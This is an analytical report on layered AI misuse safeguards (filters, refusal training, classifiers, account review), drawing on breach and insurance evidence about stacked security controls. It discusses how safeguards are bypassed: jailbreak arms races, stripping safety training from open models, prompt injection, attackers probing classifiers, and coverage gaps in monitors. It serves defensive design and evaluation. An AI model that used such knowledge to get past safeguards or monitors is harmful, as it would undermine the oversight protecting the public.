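# What Information Security Evidence on Layered Controls Implies for AI Misuse Safeguards

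## What the safeguards are and why they are stacked

Misuse safeguards are the measures a company that offers an AI model uses to keep people from getting help its rules prohibit, such as help with building a biological weapon or breaking into someone else's computers. The large providers use several measures because they do not trust any one of them to be enough. They train the model to decline prohibited requests, run separate software that checks what goes in and what comes out, and restrict or close the accounts of people who keep trying. A safeguard that can stop a prohibited request on its own is a layer, and a product's layers together are its stack.

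Information security teams have stacked controls in this way for decades, and there is some evidence on how much each added control helps. People who design or evaluate layered AI safeguards would like to use that evidence. How much of it applies depends on what the AI layers do, who operates them, and an argument about probabilities that makes adding another layer look very worthwhile.

A stack of safeguards requires a hosted model, one that users reach over the internet and cannot alter. Clifford writes in *Preventing AI Misuse*, a GPT-4-era overview for policymakers, that anyone who downloads an open model can often disable its filters by changing a few lines of code. He adds that researchers undid the safety training of several Llama models for less than $200.

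The calculations use a hypothetical product that handles 10 million conversations a day, including 1,000 in which users seek prohibited help. Refusal training, an input filter and an output classifier each miss 10% of the prohibited requests and wrongly block 0.5% of the legitimate ones. The numbers are round for convenience and don't describe any real provider.

### One request, from account to review

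When a user of this product asks for working code to exploit a flaw in a bank's servers, what the provider knows about the account can matter more than the wording of the request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safety documentation for the first model that OpenAI rates "Critical" in cyber capability. It describes a setting called Daybreak Blue, for which security professionals can apply for vetted access. On a test that asked for proof-of-concept exploits, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts that it assesses as higher risk, so that the model declines most requests that could serve both attack and defense. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists stolen identities among the weak points of identity checks, along with the exclusion of legitimate users who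 want to stay anonymous.

The next safeguard is the input filter, which checks the request before the model answers. It can range from a keyword list to a second language model that reads for meaning. If the filter blocks a request, the user gets nothing. But it can use only the request itself, and a question about a server flaw may come from the bank's own engineer. The Forum warns that such filters may block many legitimate scientific queries.

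If the filter passes the request, the model's refusal training is the next safeguard. Developers show the model examples of declined requests and of helpful, harmless answers, then reward it for responses preferred by human raters or by other AI systems working from written principles. Some also train it on prompts that testers designed to make it fail. The refusal comes from the same network that could write the exploit, so there is no separate component to inspect or switch off. According to the Forum, such training changes surface behavior and leaves the underlying capability in place. When a refusal fails, the user may therefore get a competent answer.

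The output classifier, a separate model, judges that answer and can stop it. It is the only check that can examine the harmful content itself. For Astra, OpenAI scans messages in all conversations in two tiers. A fast classifier picks out whatever touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a specially trained reasoning model then sorts the answer into a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk class. For higher-risk uses, an additional mechanism reads the model's internal activations (the numerical signals inside the network) as the model writes. If they resemble the patterns that precede harmful content, the system pauses the text while another check decides whether to block it or let it resume. Because the two tiers cover prompts as well as answers, OpenAI's stack does not divide into input filter and output classifier as neatly as the invented one.

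Filters and classifiers operate outside the model, so a provider can tighten or loosen them without retraining it. A provider can also release the same model with different protections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two forms of one model, and the form for general use has additional safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

The last step is account-level review. A user can split a harmful task into requests that are each permissible and spread them over several sessions or even several accounts. No check on a single message will find this. OpenAI escalates accounts that cross set risk thresholds to deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer. It may then add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, restrict the most sensitive capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

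Providers and their business customers have clashed over who should do this reviewing, which requires stored conversations. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic says it began keeping data for 30 days so that it could correlate activity across time and accounts, and that many enterprises, especially in regulated industries, found this difficult to accept. In November 2026 it released an early version of a compromise, as Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Customers keep the 30 days of prompts and responses in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys, and the cloud service runs Anthropic's software to scan them periodically. Both the customer and Anthropic get an alert, but only the customer can open the data and decide what to do. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments,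 the cloud company operates the safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). This arrangement suits cases of a rogue employee or a stolen login, but it looks weaker when the customer is the one misusing the model, since Anthropic would then have an alert but no transcript.

| Safeguard | What it works on | What it can do | Who runs it |
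|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The request, before an answer exists | Block it or pass it on for closer checking | The provider |
| Refusal training | The conversation so far | Decline, or answer only the safe part | The developer, during training |
| Output classifier | The answer, during or after writing | Pause it or block it | The provider |
| Account-level enforcement | The user's identity and past requests | Warn, limit, demand identity checks, ban | The provider, and in some business products the cloud company or the customer's own security team |

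### Defense in depth

Security practitioners use the term "defense in depth" for placing several controls between an attacker and a target, so that the failure of one is not enough to compromise the target. The term comes from military planning, where it means holding successive positions instead of a single front line. Around 2000, the US National Security Agency was promoting the approach as a strategy for protecting government networks.

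OpenAI uses layered controls to secure its own network. It isolates its riskier workloads so that one compromised workload or supporting service does not by itself open a way to the internet or to other internal systems. Layering also makes a weakness in any one part less worrying. When OpenAI tested Astra against 22 pieces of software modeled on those in its internal systems, the model broke into 10 of them. OpenAI does not rely on that software for its security. For example, it encloses runtimes, the programs that execute code, in containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines. It still wants the inner software to be stronger.

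Several groups have proposed the same approach for AI. *Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends that developers begin by asking which functions their safeguards cover, as in the widely used Cybersecurity Framework from the US standards agency NIST. In the stack described above, the input filter, refusal training and the output classifier all serve prevention and work on the same conversation, while account-level enforcement detects patterns and responds to them. Using three safeguards for the same function needs a justification, and the usual one is that an attack is less likely to get past all three than past any one of them.

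### Why the miss rates multiply

A layer's miss rate is the share of prohibited requests that it lets through. A false positive is a legitimate request that a layer blocks or the model refuses. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, so its miss rate on that test was 17.1% and its false positive rate was 4.7%. Even small false positive rates matter at scale. In the invented product, a single layer that wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate conversations stops about 50,000 of them a day, while it catches 900 prohibited ones.

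Now send the day's 1,000 prohibited requests through the stack. The input filter stops 900 and passes 100. The model declines 90 of those and answers 10. The output classifier blocks 9 of the 10 answers, and one gets out. In symbols, with m₁, m₂ and m₃ for the three miss rates,

stack miss rate = m₁ × m₂ × m₃ = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Stacking is appealing because three mediocre layers match a single layer that errs once in a thousand, which might be impossible to build. A fourth layer of the same quality would cut the leak to one request every ten days.

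The harm a single leaked answer can do depends on the field. OpenAI hypothesizes that an attacker seeking biological weapons would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it worries less about one response that slips past one layer. If that is right, the number of answers leaked each day overstates the danger for biological weapons, though it would not in a field where one answer is enough to do the damage.

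### What the one-in-a-thousand figure assumes

The multiplication is exact only if the layers miss independently. The second factor is the model's miss rate on the 100 requests that the filter failed to catch, and the third is the classifier's miss rate on the 10 that got past both. Independence means that these remaining requests are no harder to catch than the rest. There is good reason to doubt this, because a request that seems innocent enough to pass one check may well pass the next. The degree to which two layers miss the same requests is their overlap, measured as a correlation, which is zero when the misses are independent and one when they are identical. If all three layers miss the same 100 requests, the stack lets 100 through, and the second and third layers add only false positives. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards".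 That is a sensible precaution, but only measuring the layers on the same requests can show how much overlap remains.

The figure also assumes a fixed set of requests, but a layer's miss rate can vary enormously with the test set. On OpenAI's general evaluation of severe biology requests, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.943 out of 1 for safe responses. On a set of severe biology prompts that automated attackers had written to get past GPT models, the same model, again without its filters and classifiers, refused 10.3%. Astra refused 98.2% of that second set, but those prompts were aimed largely at its predecessors. An adaptive attacker changes the request after seeing what is blocked, so OpenAI also tests with attackers that adjust over several turns.

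The multiplication also assumes that each person tries only once. If every attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, someone who makes 100 attempts gets through at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Account-level enforcement, which the multiplication leaves out, can limit further attempts, though it cannot take back an answer already given. If the provider closed the account after ten attempts, the chance would fall to about 1%, provided that the person did not come back under another name.

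Finally, the layers must not affect one another, but in real products they do. Sometimes this helps, as when a flag on an account makes the model's refusals stricter. In OpenAI's two-tier monitor it hurts, because the reasoning model checks only what the fast classifiers send to it and so never sees a prohibited answer that they miss. If the fast stage missed 10%, and the reasoning model missed 10% of what it received, the pair would catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and miss 19%. Treating them as two layers and multiplying their miss rates would give 1%. By the definition of a layer they count as one, because the fast stage cannot block anything by itself. It can only save the reasoning model from checking every conversation. OpenAI reduces the danger by running more than one fast classifier and escalating whatever any of them flags.

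## How people who misuse AI differ from network intruders

A person makes each of the day's 1,000 prohibited requests and decides how often to try, what to change after a refusal and when to give up. Most of the information security evidence on such decisions comes from people who break into computer networks, and people who misuse an AI product are in a different position. IAPS separates attacks on a model from attacks that use a model to harm someone else, and notes that threat catalogs adapted from cybersecurity usually concentrate on attacks on the model. Misuse is the other kind, though a misuser often has to get past safeguards to do it. NIST points out in draft guidance that the risk depends partly on the motives, resources and constraints of the people involved, as well as on the model.

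### What they want and where they start

Intruders want access to a network, and they have to get it from outside. They use it to siphon off processing power, steal or alter information, degrade the network or extort its owner, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers a year of break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident-response firm. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 32% of the cases and by deceiving someone over the phone in 11%.

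People who misuse AI usually start with a valid account on a service that exists to answer them. They want an answer or a piece of work, such as a program or a thousand personalized messages. The closest comparison in security is the insider, whom the Government of Canada (2022) describes as particularly dangerous because of existing access to protected internal networks. But insiders who steal take something their employer never meant to give them, whereas many of the answers misusers want are ones an AI provider would give to other users. Access controls therefore address only part of the problem, and the layers also have to judge the content and its probable use.

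Misuse can be very hard to recognize one request at a time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a buyer who used Claude to obtain goods for Russian government and defense customers through a third country. The requests were mundane ones for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches.

Some misusers do break in first. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took an AI API key (a credential that lets software call a model) from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. In such a case, the provider can infer little about the person using the account from its clean history.

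The same person can also be an AI misuser and a network intruder at different times. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. It found that 69% had sought help with developing capabilities, mostly malware, while only 6.5% had used the model for lateral movement, or moving between machines inside a breached network. The provider therefore mostly sees intruders while they are preparing, before any network defender could see them. This may be changing, since between the first and second halves of the year studied, requests for capability development fell by 12%, while requests to find accounts on a target's systems, which imply that the attacker is already inside, rose by 8.9%.

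### What a try costs and what a block reveals

Some intrusion attempts take almost no effort, such as scanning the internet for unpatched machines. Targeted attempts take more, because they require a caller with a convincing story or a flaw that nobody has reported. Someone misusing AI can make an attempt with a single message, and each attempt stays that easy unless the provider imposes limits, bans or identity checks.

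A refused user also learns of the refusal at once. The wording may even show which layer acted, since a model's own refusal tends to read differently from a fixed notice. Anthropic describes an AI developer that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning and sent the model more than 12,000 test requests. Nearly all failed, and the developer then ran a larger campaign using the few methods that had worked.

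Intruders learn from blocks as well. Anthropic links one group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage operation, and reports that the group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. Intruders can run such tests in private because anyone can buy most commercial security products. Nobody outside an AI provider has a copy of its output classifier, so people who misuse AI have to test on the live service, where the provider can watch. Failed attempts are therefore more useful to an AI provider than to most network defenders, if someone reviews them.

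### What the defender can see

In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median time between an intruder's entry and detection was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. Victims noticed the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%. Espionage groups favor equipment such as VPN devices and routers, which usually lack the monitoring software that runs on ordinary computers.

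An AI provider is in principle much better placed than a network defender to detect misuse, because every request and answer passes through its systems. But it sees only the conversation, not the laboratory, the bank account or the victim, and victims may never learn that an AI model was involved. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of a Cambodian scam operation that began after a tip from WhatsApp.

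Providers have also agreed to limit how much they see of some users' conversations. One platform that Anthropic investigated served dozens of life-science researchers in regions that Anthropic does not serve, and hid the content by using a service that stores no conversations. Even the 30 days of data that Anthropic now keeps is short by the standards of network security. Kutscher considers the usual 90 days of logs too short, because some intruders stay for nearly 400 days and the record of how they got in is gone by the time anyone looks. A misuser who spreads a project over several months would benefit from the same gap in the records.

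### Whether harm can be contained

Network defenders usually have some time between an intruder's entry and the harm, which they can use to shut the intruder out, replace stolen passwords and restore machines from backups. That interval is one reason detection is worthwhile even when prevention fails, but it has become less dependable. Many break-ins involve one group that gets in and another that does the damage, and the median time between the first entry and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Ransomware groups now attack the backups too, and stolen data is as hard to recall as an AI answer.

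A provider can't take back an answer it has given, but it can refuse the next one. How much that helps depends on how many answers the misuser needs. In the invented product, the chance of getting one prohibited answer within ten attempts is 1%. If the project requires two, and each attempt succeeds independently, the chance falls to about 0.0045%, or 1 in 22,000. The real chance would be higher, because a person who has found something that works will use it again. But the example shows why account-level enforcement can help much more against a long project than against a single dangerous answer, and why it needs to act soon after the first success.

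### Whether another supplier will do

Some network intruders need a particular target, such as a spy who wants one ministry's mail, but a criminal who wants money can rob another company. People who misuse AI are more often like the criminal, because they can use any sufficiently capable model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) mentions operators who use different models at different steps of their work, and the platform for life-science researchers sent a competitor's model prompts that Claude would refuse. A block by one provider may therefore prevent a lot of misuse on its own service but less harm overall.

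### Five kinds of misuser

Curious users want to find out whether the model will give a prohibited answer, and most have no use for it. They resemble the thrill-seekers in the Canadian classification, who often rely on widely available tools that take little skill. A single layer probably stops most curious users, but some publish what they find. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, observe that bloggers maintain lists of working bypasses, which people with worse intentions then use.

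Fraudsters want volume. A China-based app studio built more than 20 dating apps with Claude and used the model to play the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas talking with at least 25,000 users. Each conversation looked like an ordinary companion service, so safeguards that judge one conversation at a time had little to catch. Fraudsters have the same motive as the cybercriminals network defenders know, but they don't have to break into anything. Limits on how much an account can do should hinder them more than a better classifier would.

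Organized criminals are the class of attacker that carries over most directly from network security to AI misuse. The Cambodian operation ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation schemes at the same time and, like organized scam groups generally, used whichever story suited the victim. The ShinyHunters affiliates were themselves network intruders. Security researchers have observed for years that such groups divide labor, weigh costs and change methods when one stops making money.

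One kind of state group that uses AI is the espionage service that already breaks into networks. The group linked to Midnight Blizzard had more than 20 organizations in its plans and operations, many of them in Ukraine. The other kind is scientists at state institutions who want help with research that could serve medicine or weapons, and they have no counterpart among network intruders. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It doesn't claim that the scientists in its published cases intended harm. They concealed their identities and locations, but their work often looked legitimate.

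The misuser who worries AI developers most is a lone person seeking mass harm, and evidence from information security is least useful for this case. Among network intruders, terrorist groups have the closest motive. The Canadian account lists them among the less sophisticated actors, whose attacks often do no lasting damage except to reputation. A capable model might supply the skill they lack. There is little evidence about lone people seeking mass harm, and all five of Anthropic's published biology cases involve working scientists. Anthropic observes that openly stated malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor, and requests that state it should be among the easier ones to catch. A designer can't learn much about an event this rare and destructive from statistics on data breaches, which are frequent and mostly survivable.

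Technical skill may be a misleading guide to the risk posed by people who misuse AI, although security teams often rank adversaries by skill and build their defenses accordingly. Guru and colleagues gave each banned account a risk score and found that technical sophistication correlated with the rest of the score at only 0.28. The riskiest actors stood out for using the model for hands-on work inside a network. The sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, and Claude graded the sophistication, so the correlation is a rough estimate.

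### Does safety training repeat security's patching race?

Williams-King and colleagues, most of them at the AI institute Mila in Montreal, think AI developers are repeating a mistake the security field has already made. They describe an arms race in which attackers find a way past a model's refusal training, the developer trains against it, and attackers find another. Finding a new bypass takes little effort, and a language model can produce variations automatically, while a defense takes substantial work and often fails to generalize. They cite a study that compared nine attacks and four defenses and found the defenses "generally ineffective". One simple bypass kept working on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months.

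They trace the race to two design faults. The first is the lack of a boundary between instructions and data. In older programming languages such as C, a bug can let an attacker's input overwrite the memory that controls a program, so data acts as commands. Language models likewise receive the developer's instructions and the user's text as one sequence. The second fault is that developers train the model on other things first and teach it to refuse afterwards, much as engineers tried to secure the internet's routing system after the world had come to depend on it. There will always be more possible inputs than the later training can cover.

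They argue that decades of research on securing languages like C had little success, and that what worked was using languages that rule out such bugs or proving mathematically that the code is correct. They predict that attackers will keep defeating AI safeguards until developers adopt similarly principled designs. For instance, a simple program might verify a proof that a proposed action is harmless before the model carries it out. They concede that such a proof would have to cover human intentions, which are difficult to formalize.

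The analogy is strong on cost but weaker on repair, because software flaws often have an exact fix. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In that attack, someone enters text on a web page and the site's database executes it as a command. Programmers can now send user input separately so that the database never treats it as a command, and the once-common attack has become rare. No equivalent fix exists for prompt injection, in which text planted in a document or web page takes control of a model that reads it. The model only predicts the next piece of text and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C thinks there may never be a full fix, and that developers should try to make such attacks less likely and less harmful.

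Misuse is even further from an exact fix than prompt injection. In prompt injection, a stranger disguises text as an instruction, whereas a misuser is the account holder, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. A perfect way to separate instructions from data would stop prompt injection but not misuse, because someone would still have to decide which genuine instructions the model should refuse. This distinction weakens some of the evidence that Williams-King and colleagues offer. The 22-month bypass let users override developers' instructions, which is a different failure from a model helping someone build a weapon.

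Retraining a model against a reported bypass changes the probability that the model will comply with a prohibited request. Suppose refusal training misses 10% of prohibited requests and the developer then trains on 50 known bypasses. The miss rate on those 50 may drop almost to zero while the rate on unreported bypasses stays near 10%.

In another respect, AI providers have an easier job than network defenders because they can fix flaws more quickly. Attackers now exploit software flaws an estimated seven days, on average, before the vendor releases a patch, and customers then have to install it. The provider of a hosted model can change a filter once for everybody. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a bypass once they know about it. However, people who find one often have no good way to report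 it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 vendors offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. The NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute have suggested that rewards for reporting bypasses could help, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

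The prediction that attackers "win" has held up so far if winning means that some bypass always exists. UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) reports that the AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, although the safeguards had improved. But the designer of a stack wants bypasses to be rare, difficult and noticeable, which is possible even if the race never ends. Williams-King and colleagues are also writing mainly about one layer, refusal training. They accept that engineers who can't rebuild a system can put a secure layer on top, which is roughly what providers attempt with filters and classifiers. However, these layers are also probabilistic, which weakens the parallel.

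Security controls such as email filters are a better precedent for AI safeguards than patches are, because they also judge text and make errors in both directions. As automated controls improved, email phishing fell to 6% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, and attackers turned to the telephone. AI products can still use exact controls. David C recommends using ordinary code to limit what a model can do. For example, a model without a tool for reaching the network can't scan one, whatever a user persuades it to attempt. A provider can also withhold its most capable model from unverified accounts, which works as well as the identity checks do. Neither measure stops an ordinary customer from misusing a routine answer.

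### Which security findings can carry over

The shift from email to telephone is an example of displacement, in which attackers move to another method, target or supplier when defenders close one. Displacement is one of four security findings that matter for an AI stack. The others are that each added control tends to help less than the last, that false alarms can overwhelm the people who handle them, and that a new control can add to the attack surface, meaning every part of a system that an attacker can reach and try to exploit. Each finding held in networks under certain conditions, and a designer can check whether an AI product meets those conditions.

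| Finding in security | What made it true there | Whether AI products meet the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns: each added control helps less than the last | Controls stop many of the same common attacks, and the attacks that remain are the ones no control handles well | Probably, and perhaps to a greater degree, since three layers judge the same conversation |
| Displacement: attackers move when defenders close a route | Another method or victim serves the same goal, and switching is cheap | Yes for fraud and much cybercrime, where several models will do. Less so where only one model has the needed ability, or where the weaker substitutes give little help |
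| False-positive burden: staff can't keep up with alarms | Attacks are rare among legitimate events, and a person has to examine each alarm | The first part holds, with one prohibited request in 10,000 in the invented product. The second holds only for account review. Filters and classifiers act by themselves, so the cost falls on the legitimate users they block |
| Added attack surface: a control gives attackers a new way in | The control is software that attackers can reach, and it has privileged access or escapes monitoring, as VPN devices often do | Partly. A classifier that only returns a verdict offers little to take over. Stored conversations, identity documents and tools that reviewers use are worth stealing or abusing |

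## What breach and insurance data say about adding controls

A company that installs a security control can rarely tell what the control prevented, because it can't observe what would have happened without it. Researchers and insurers with records from many companies can compare the companies that have the control with those that don't. These comparisons are the best evidence in security of how much an added control helps, but they are easy to misread.

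### The controls that go with fewer breaches

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 such studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities. It included only studies of real organizations facing real attackers that measured outcomes for the organization as a whole, such as insurance claims. This excluded tests of whether antivirus software recognizes certain strains of malware. The same standard would exclude most of the safeguard figures in an AI system card, because a miss rate on test prompts describes how a layer performs, not the harm that followed.

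The studies differed too much in design to average their results, so Woods and Seymour extracted 128 variables, grouped similar ones and looked for controls that consistently ranked high across studies. Attack surface was the strongest predictor of incidents. Much of a company's attack surface comes from its size. Among web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and tens of security indicators together explained only another 3%. A company can reduce the rest of its attack surface without shrinking its business by hardening its machines, for example by closing unused network ports or enforcing secure settings.

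Patching speed came second. In claims data from the insurer Coalition, companies with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to file a claim, and those running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely.

This order makes technical sense. An intruder needs only one reachable weakness, and taking a system off the internet makes all its weaknesses unreachable from there, including those nobody has found. Patching fixes only known flaws, and only after someone installs the patch. But researchers can scan internet-facing equipment from outside, but not internal controls, so the ranking partly reflects what was easy to measure. Woods and Seymour call this a searchlight effect and warn against reading much into a lack of findings about a control.

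Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires proof of identity besides the password, gave the most puzzling results. It cut the risk of compromise by 99% on Microsoft accounts, but was the weakest of eleven controls in a study of whole companies by the insurance broker Marsh. Some of those companies may have faced attackers who could get around MFA. Woods and Seymour also suspect inconsistent rollout, since an intruder can still get in through any account without it.

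Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organization implements a control matters more than whether it has one. Patching and hardening are continuing work by administrators, and neither can be bought as a finished product. They found no evidence that would justify requiring every company to adopt a particular control. Industry produced most of the studies, without conventional peer review. Woods and Seymour are somewhat more confident in the evidence because it favors routine maintenance, when one might expect industry studies to favor things industry can sell.

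### Why a control that works can look harmful

Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), proposed a causal model of threat, exposure, security and harm. Threat is the attackers' activity against an organization. Exposure is the number of ways in and the value of what is inside. Security is how well the organization defends itself, which researchers can only infer from indicators such as patching speed. Threat causes harm, exposure amplifies it and security reduces it. A study that relates security directly to harm leaves out threat and exposure, which differ systematically between companies with strong and weak defenses. Woods and Böhme show that in such studies, higher security spending, or even applying updates, can be associated with more compromise.

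Suppose a control halves the chance of a breach at any company that adopts it. Banks attract many attackers, so their yearly chance of a breach is 20% without the control and 10% with it. For small retailers, the figures are 4% and 2%. Most banks have the control and most retailers do not.

| | Companies with the control | Breaches among them | Companies without it | Breaches among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
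| Banks | 900 | 90 | 100 | 20 |
| Retailers | 100 | 2 | 900 | 36 |
| All | 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 | 56 |

Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that the control raises the risk from 5.6% to 9.2%. Differences in detection can widen the error. If companies with the control notice 90% of their breaches and the others notice half, the records will show about 83 breaches at companies with the control and 28 at the others.

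Comparing banks with banks recovers the true effect here, but real industries are less uniform. Trend Micro, a security vendor, found in *Cyber Risk Structure* that organizations in the same industry still vary substantially in exposure and in how heavily attackers target them. Researchers often have no measure of threat. In *More Security, less Harm?*, von Skarczinski, Dreissigacker and Teuteberg (2022) applied the Woods and Böhme model to 493 German firms that had lost money in a cyber incident, and had to assume that a firm's characteristics reflected the threat it faced. Firms with more resources had more security measures and also higher costs. Advanced measures, such as penetration tests and simulated failures, were associated with less disruption to systems, but no group of measures had a separate effect on costs. About 99% of the firms had antivirus software and a firewall, so these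 controls can't explain why some firms fared worse than others.

Causation can also run from breaches to controls. Gandal, Moore and colleagues (2023) note in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* that firms often invest in security because they have just been breached. In their survey of Israeli firms, they corrected for this with an instrumental variable, which influences whether a firm takes precautions but has no other connection to whether attackers succeed. After the correction, precautions did appear to help. Woods and Seymour report that with six easy measures, including password rules and up-to-date software, the share of firms that suffered an attack fell from 80% to 42%.

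AI providers can make the same mistake with their own records. If a provider applies stricter limits to higher-risk accounts, as OpenAI does, it could well count the most violations where its safeguards are strictest. A provider that installs a better classifier will also record more misuse the next month, even if the amount of misuse has not changed. To measure the classifier's effect, the provider has to compare similar accounts with and without it, and use the same separate check on both groups to find prohibited answers that got through.

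### Marsh McLennan's questionnaires and claims

The largest published comparison of controls with insurance claims comes from Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the broker Marsh. The method dates from 2023, when Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of US claims and reports of possible claims. For each control, the analysts calculated a "signal strength":

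signal strength = P(event | company lacks the control) ÷ P(event | company has the control).

A value of 2 means companies without the control had events at twice the rate of companies with it. Hardening scored 5.58, nearly twice the 2.92 for managing administrator rights on individual computers.

The hardening figure depends on the few companies without the control, because 96% said they had it. The report puts the overall rate of events at 9.6%. If that rate applies to the companies that answered, about 8% of those with hardening had an event, against 45% of those without it. The companies without hardening probably lacked other protections too. Differences between companies may also explain the patching scores. Aiming to patch high-severity flaws within seven days scored 2.19, while aiming to patch the more dangerous critical flaws as quickly scored only 1.57. Only 24% of companies had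 the high-severity target, against 53% for critical flaws, so its higher score may reflect how diligent those companies were as much as the protection it gave them.

Marsh McLennan warns against multiplying such scores to estimate the value of a stack of controls, because it tested each control in isolation and companies that have one control tend to have others. Multiplying the top three, which include 2.23 for advanced security software on individual machines, would imply a 36-fold reduction in risk.

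In the same report, requiring MFA only for administrators' accounts scored 0.85, and requiring it for the most sensitive data scored 0.84, so companies with either rule had slightly more events than those without. Companies that required MFA for both and for all remote logins did better, with a combined score of 1.44.

The 2025 edition compared thousands of questionnaires with claims. By then many more companies had the basic controls. Between the two editions, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), use of endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches individual computers for signs of attack, rose from 82% to 91%. The analysts therefore looked more closely at how companies used them. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) gives the main figures:

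- Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event.
- Each additional 25% of workstations and laptops running EDR went with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach.
- Companies whose MFA resists phishing had a 9% lower likelihood of a breach than companies with other kinds.

If the reductions in breaches from endpoint detection and response (EDR) compound, a company that extends EDR from a quarter of its computers to all of them would see about 27% fewer breaches. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports a further reduction at companies that set EDR to block what it detected.

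These are correlations, and under the causal model they could be biased in either direction. For example, companies that rehearse have fewer breaches. Marsh believes that rehearsing leads companies to improve other defenses, but well-run companies may simply do both.

Respondents also have an interest in giving favorable answers. Insurers treat many of these controls as a minimum requirement, so a company that answers "no" may lose coverage or pay a higher premium. Even without that incentive, IT staff in the German survey rated their firms' security higher than other respondents did, though von Skarczinski and colleagues could not tell whether the IT staff were overrating it or were better informed. The 2023 patching questions asked for a company's target time, which can be much shorter than the time its staff actually take.

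The claims data also leaves out breaches that nobody notices and companies without insurance. Marsh earns money by advising clients on the controls it ranks, and readers outside the company can't check the data.

### Coverage: where each layer runs

The finding on partial coverage is the most useful one for an AI stack because it does not depend on the exact size of any effect. A provider may truthfully say that its product has an output classifier even if the classifier runs on only some routes to the model. Suppose some prohibited requests in the invented product arrive by a route protected only by refusal training. That route lets through 10% of them, while the full stack lets through 0.1% if its layers miss independently. The table also shows the effect of adding a fourth layer, with the same 10% miss rate, to the covered routes.

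| Share of the 1,000 prohibited requests on the uncovered route | Answers leaked per day with three layers | Answers leaked per day with a fourth layer on covered routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 20.1 |

An uncovered route that carries 1% of prohibited requests doubles the number that get through. If it carries 5%, adding a fourth layer to the other routes barely reduces the total. If the layers tend to miss the same requests, the covered routes leak more and the uncovered route matters less by comparison. The relevant measure is the uncovered route's share of prohibited requests, which may be far higher than its share of ordinary traffic once people discover that it is easier.

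An audit of coverage goes through the routes and asks, for every layer, whether it runs there and whether it can block.

| Where a gap can appear | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Products and models | Do older models and special versions have the same layers as the flagship? |
| Interfaces | Do the layers run on the programming interface, or API, as well as in the chat application? |
| Resellers | Who operates the layers, and how soon does an update reach them? |
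| Languages | What are the miss rate and the false positive rate in each major language? |
| File types | Does the layer examine images, audio and uploaded documents, or only typed text? |
| Exempted customers | Which layers are off or looser, for how many accounts, and who approved them? |

Providers answered some of these questions in documents they published in 2026. OpenAI says it monitors all of Astra's conversations. An auditor could test that claim, though it holds only for the fast classifiers and not for the reasoning model behind them. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos have different safeguards, so a miss rate measured on one doesn't apply to the other.

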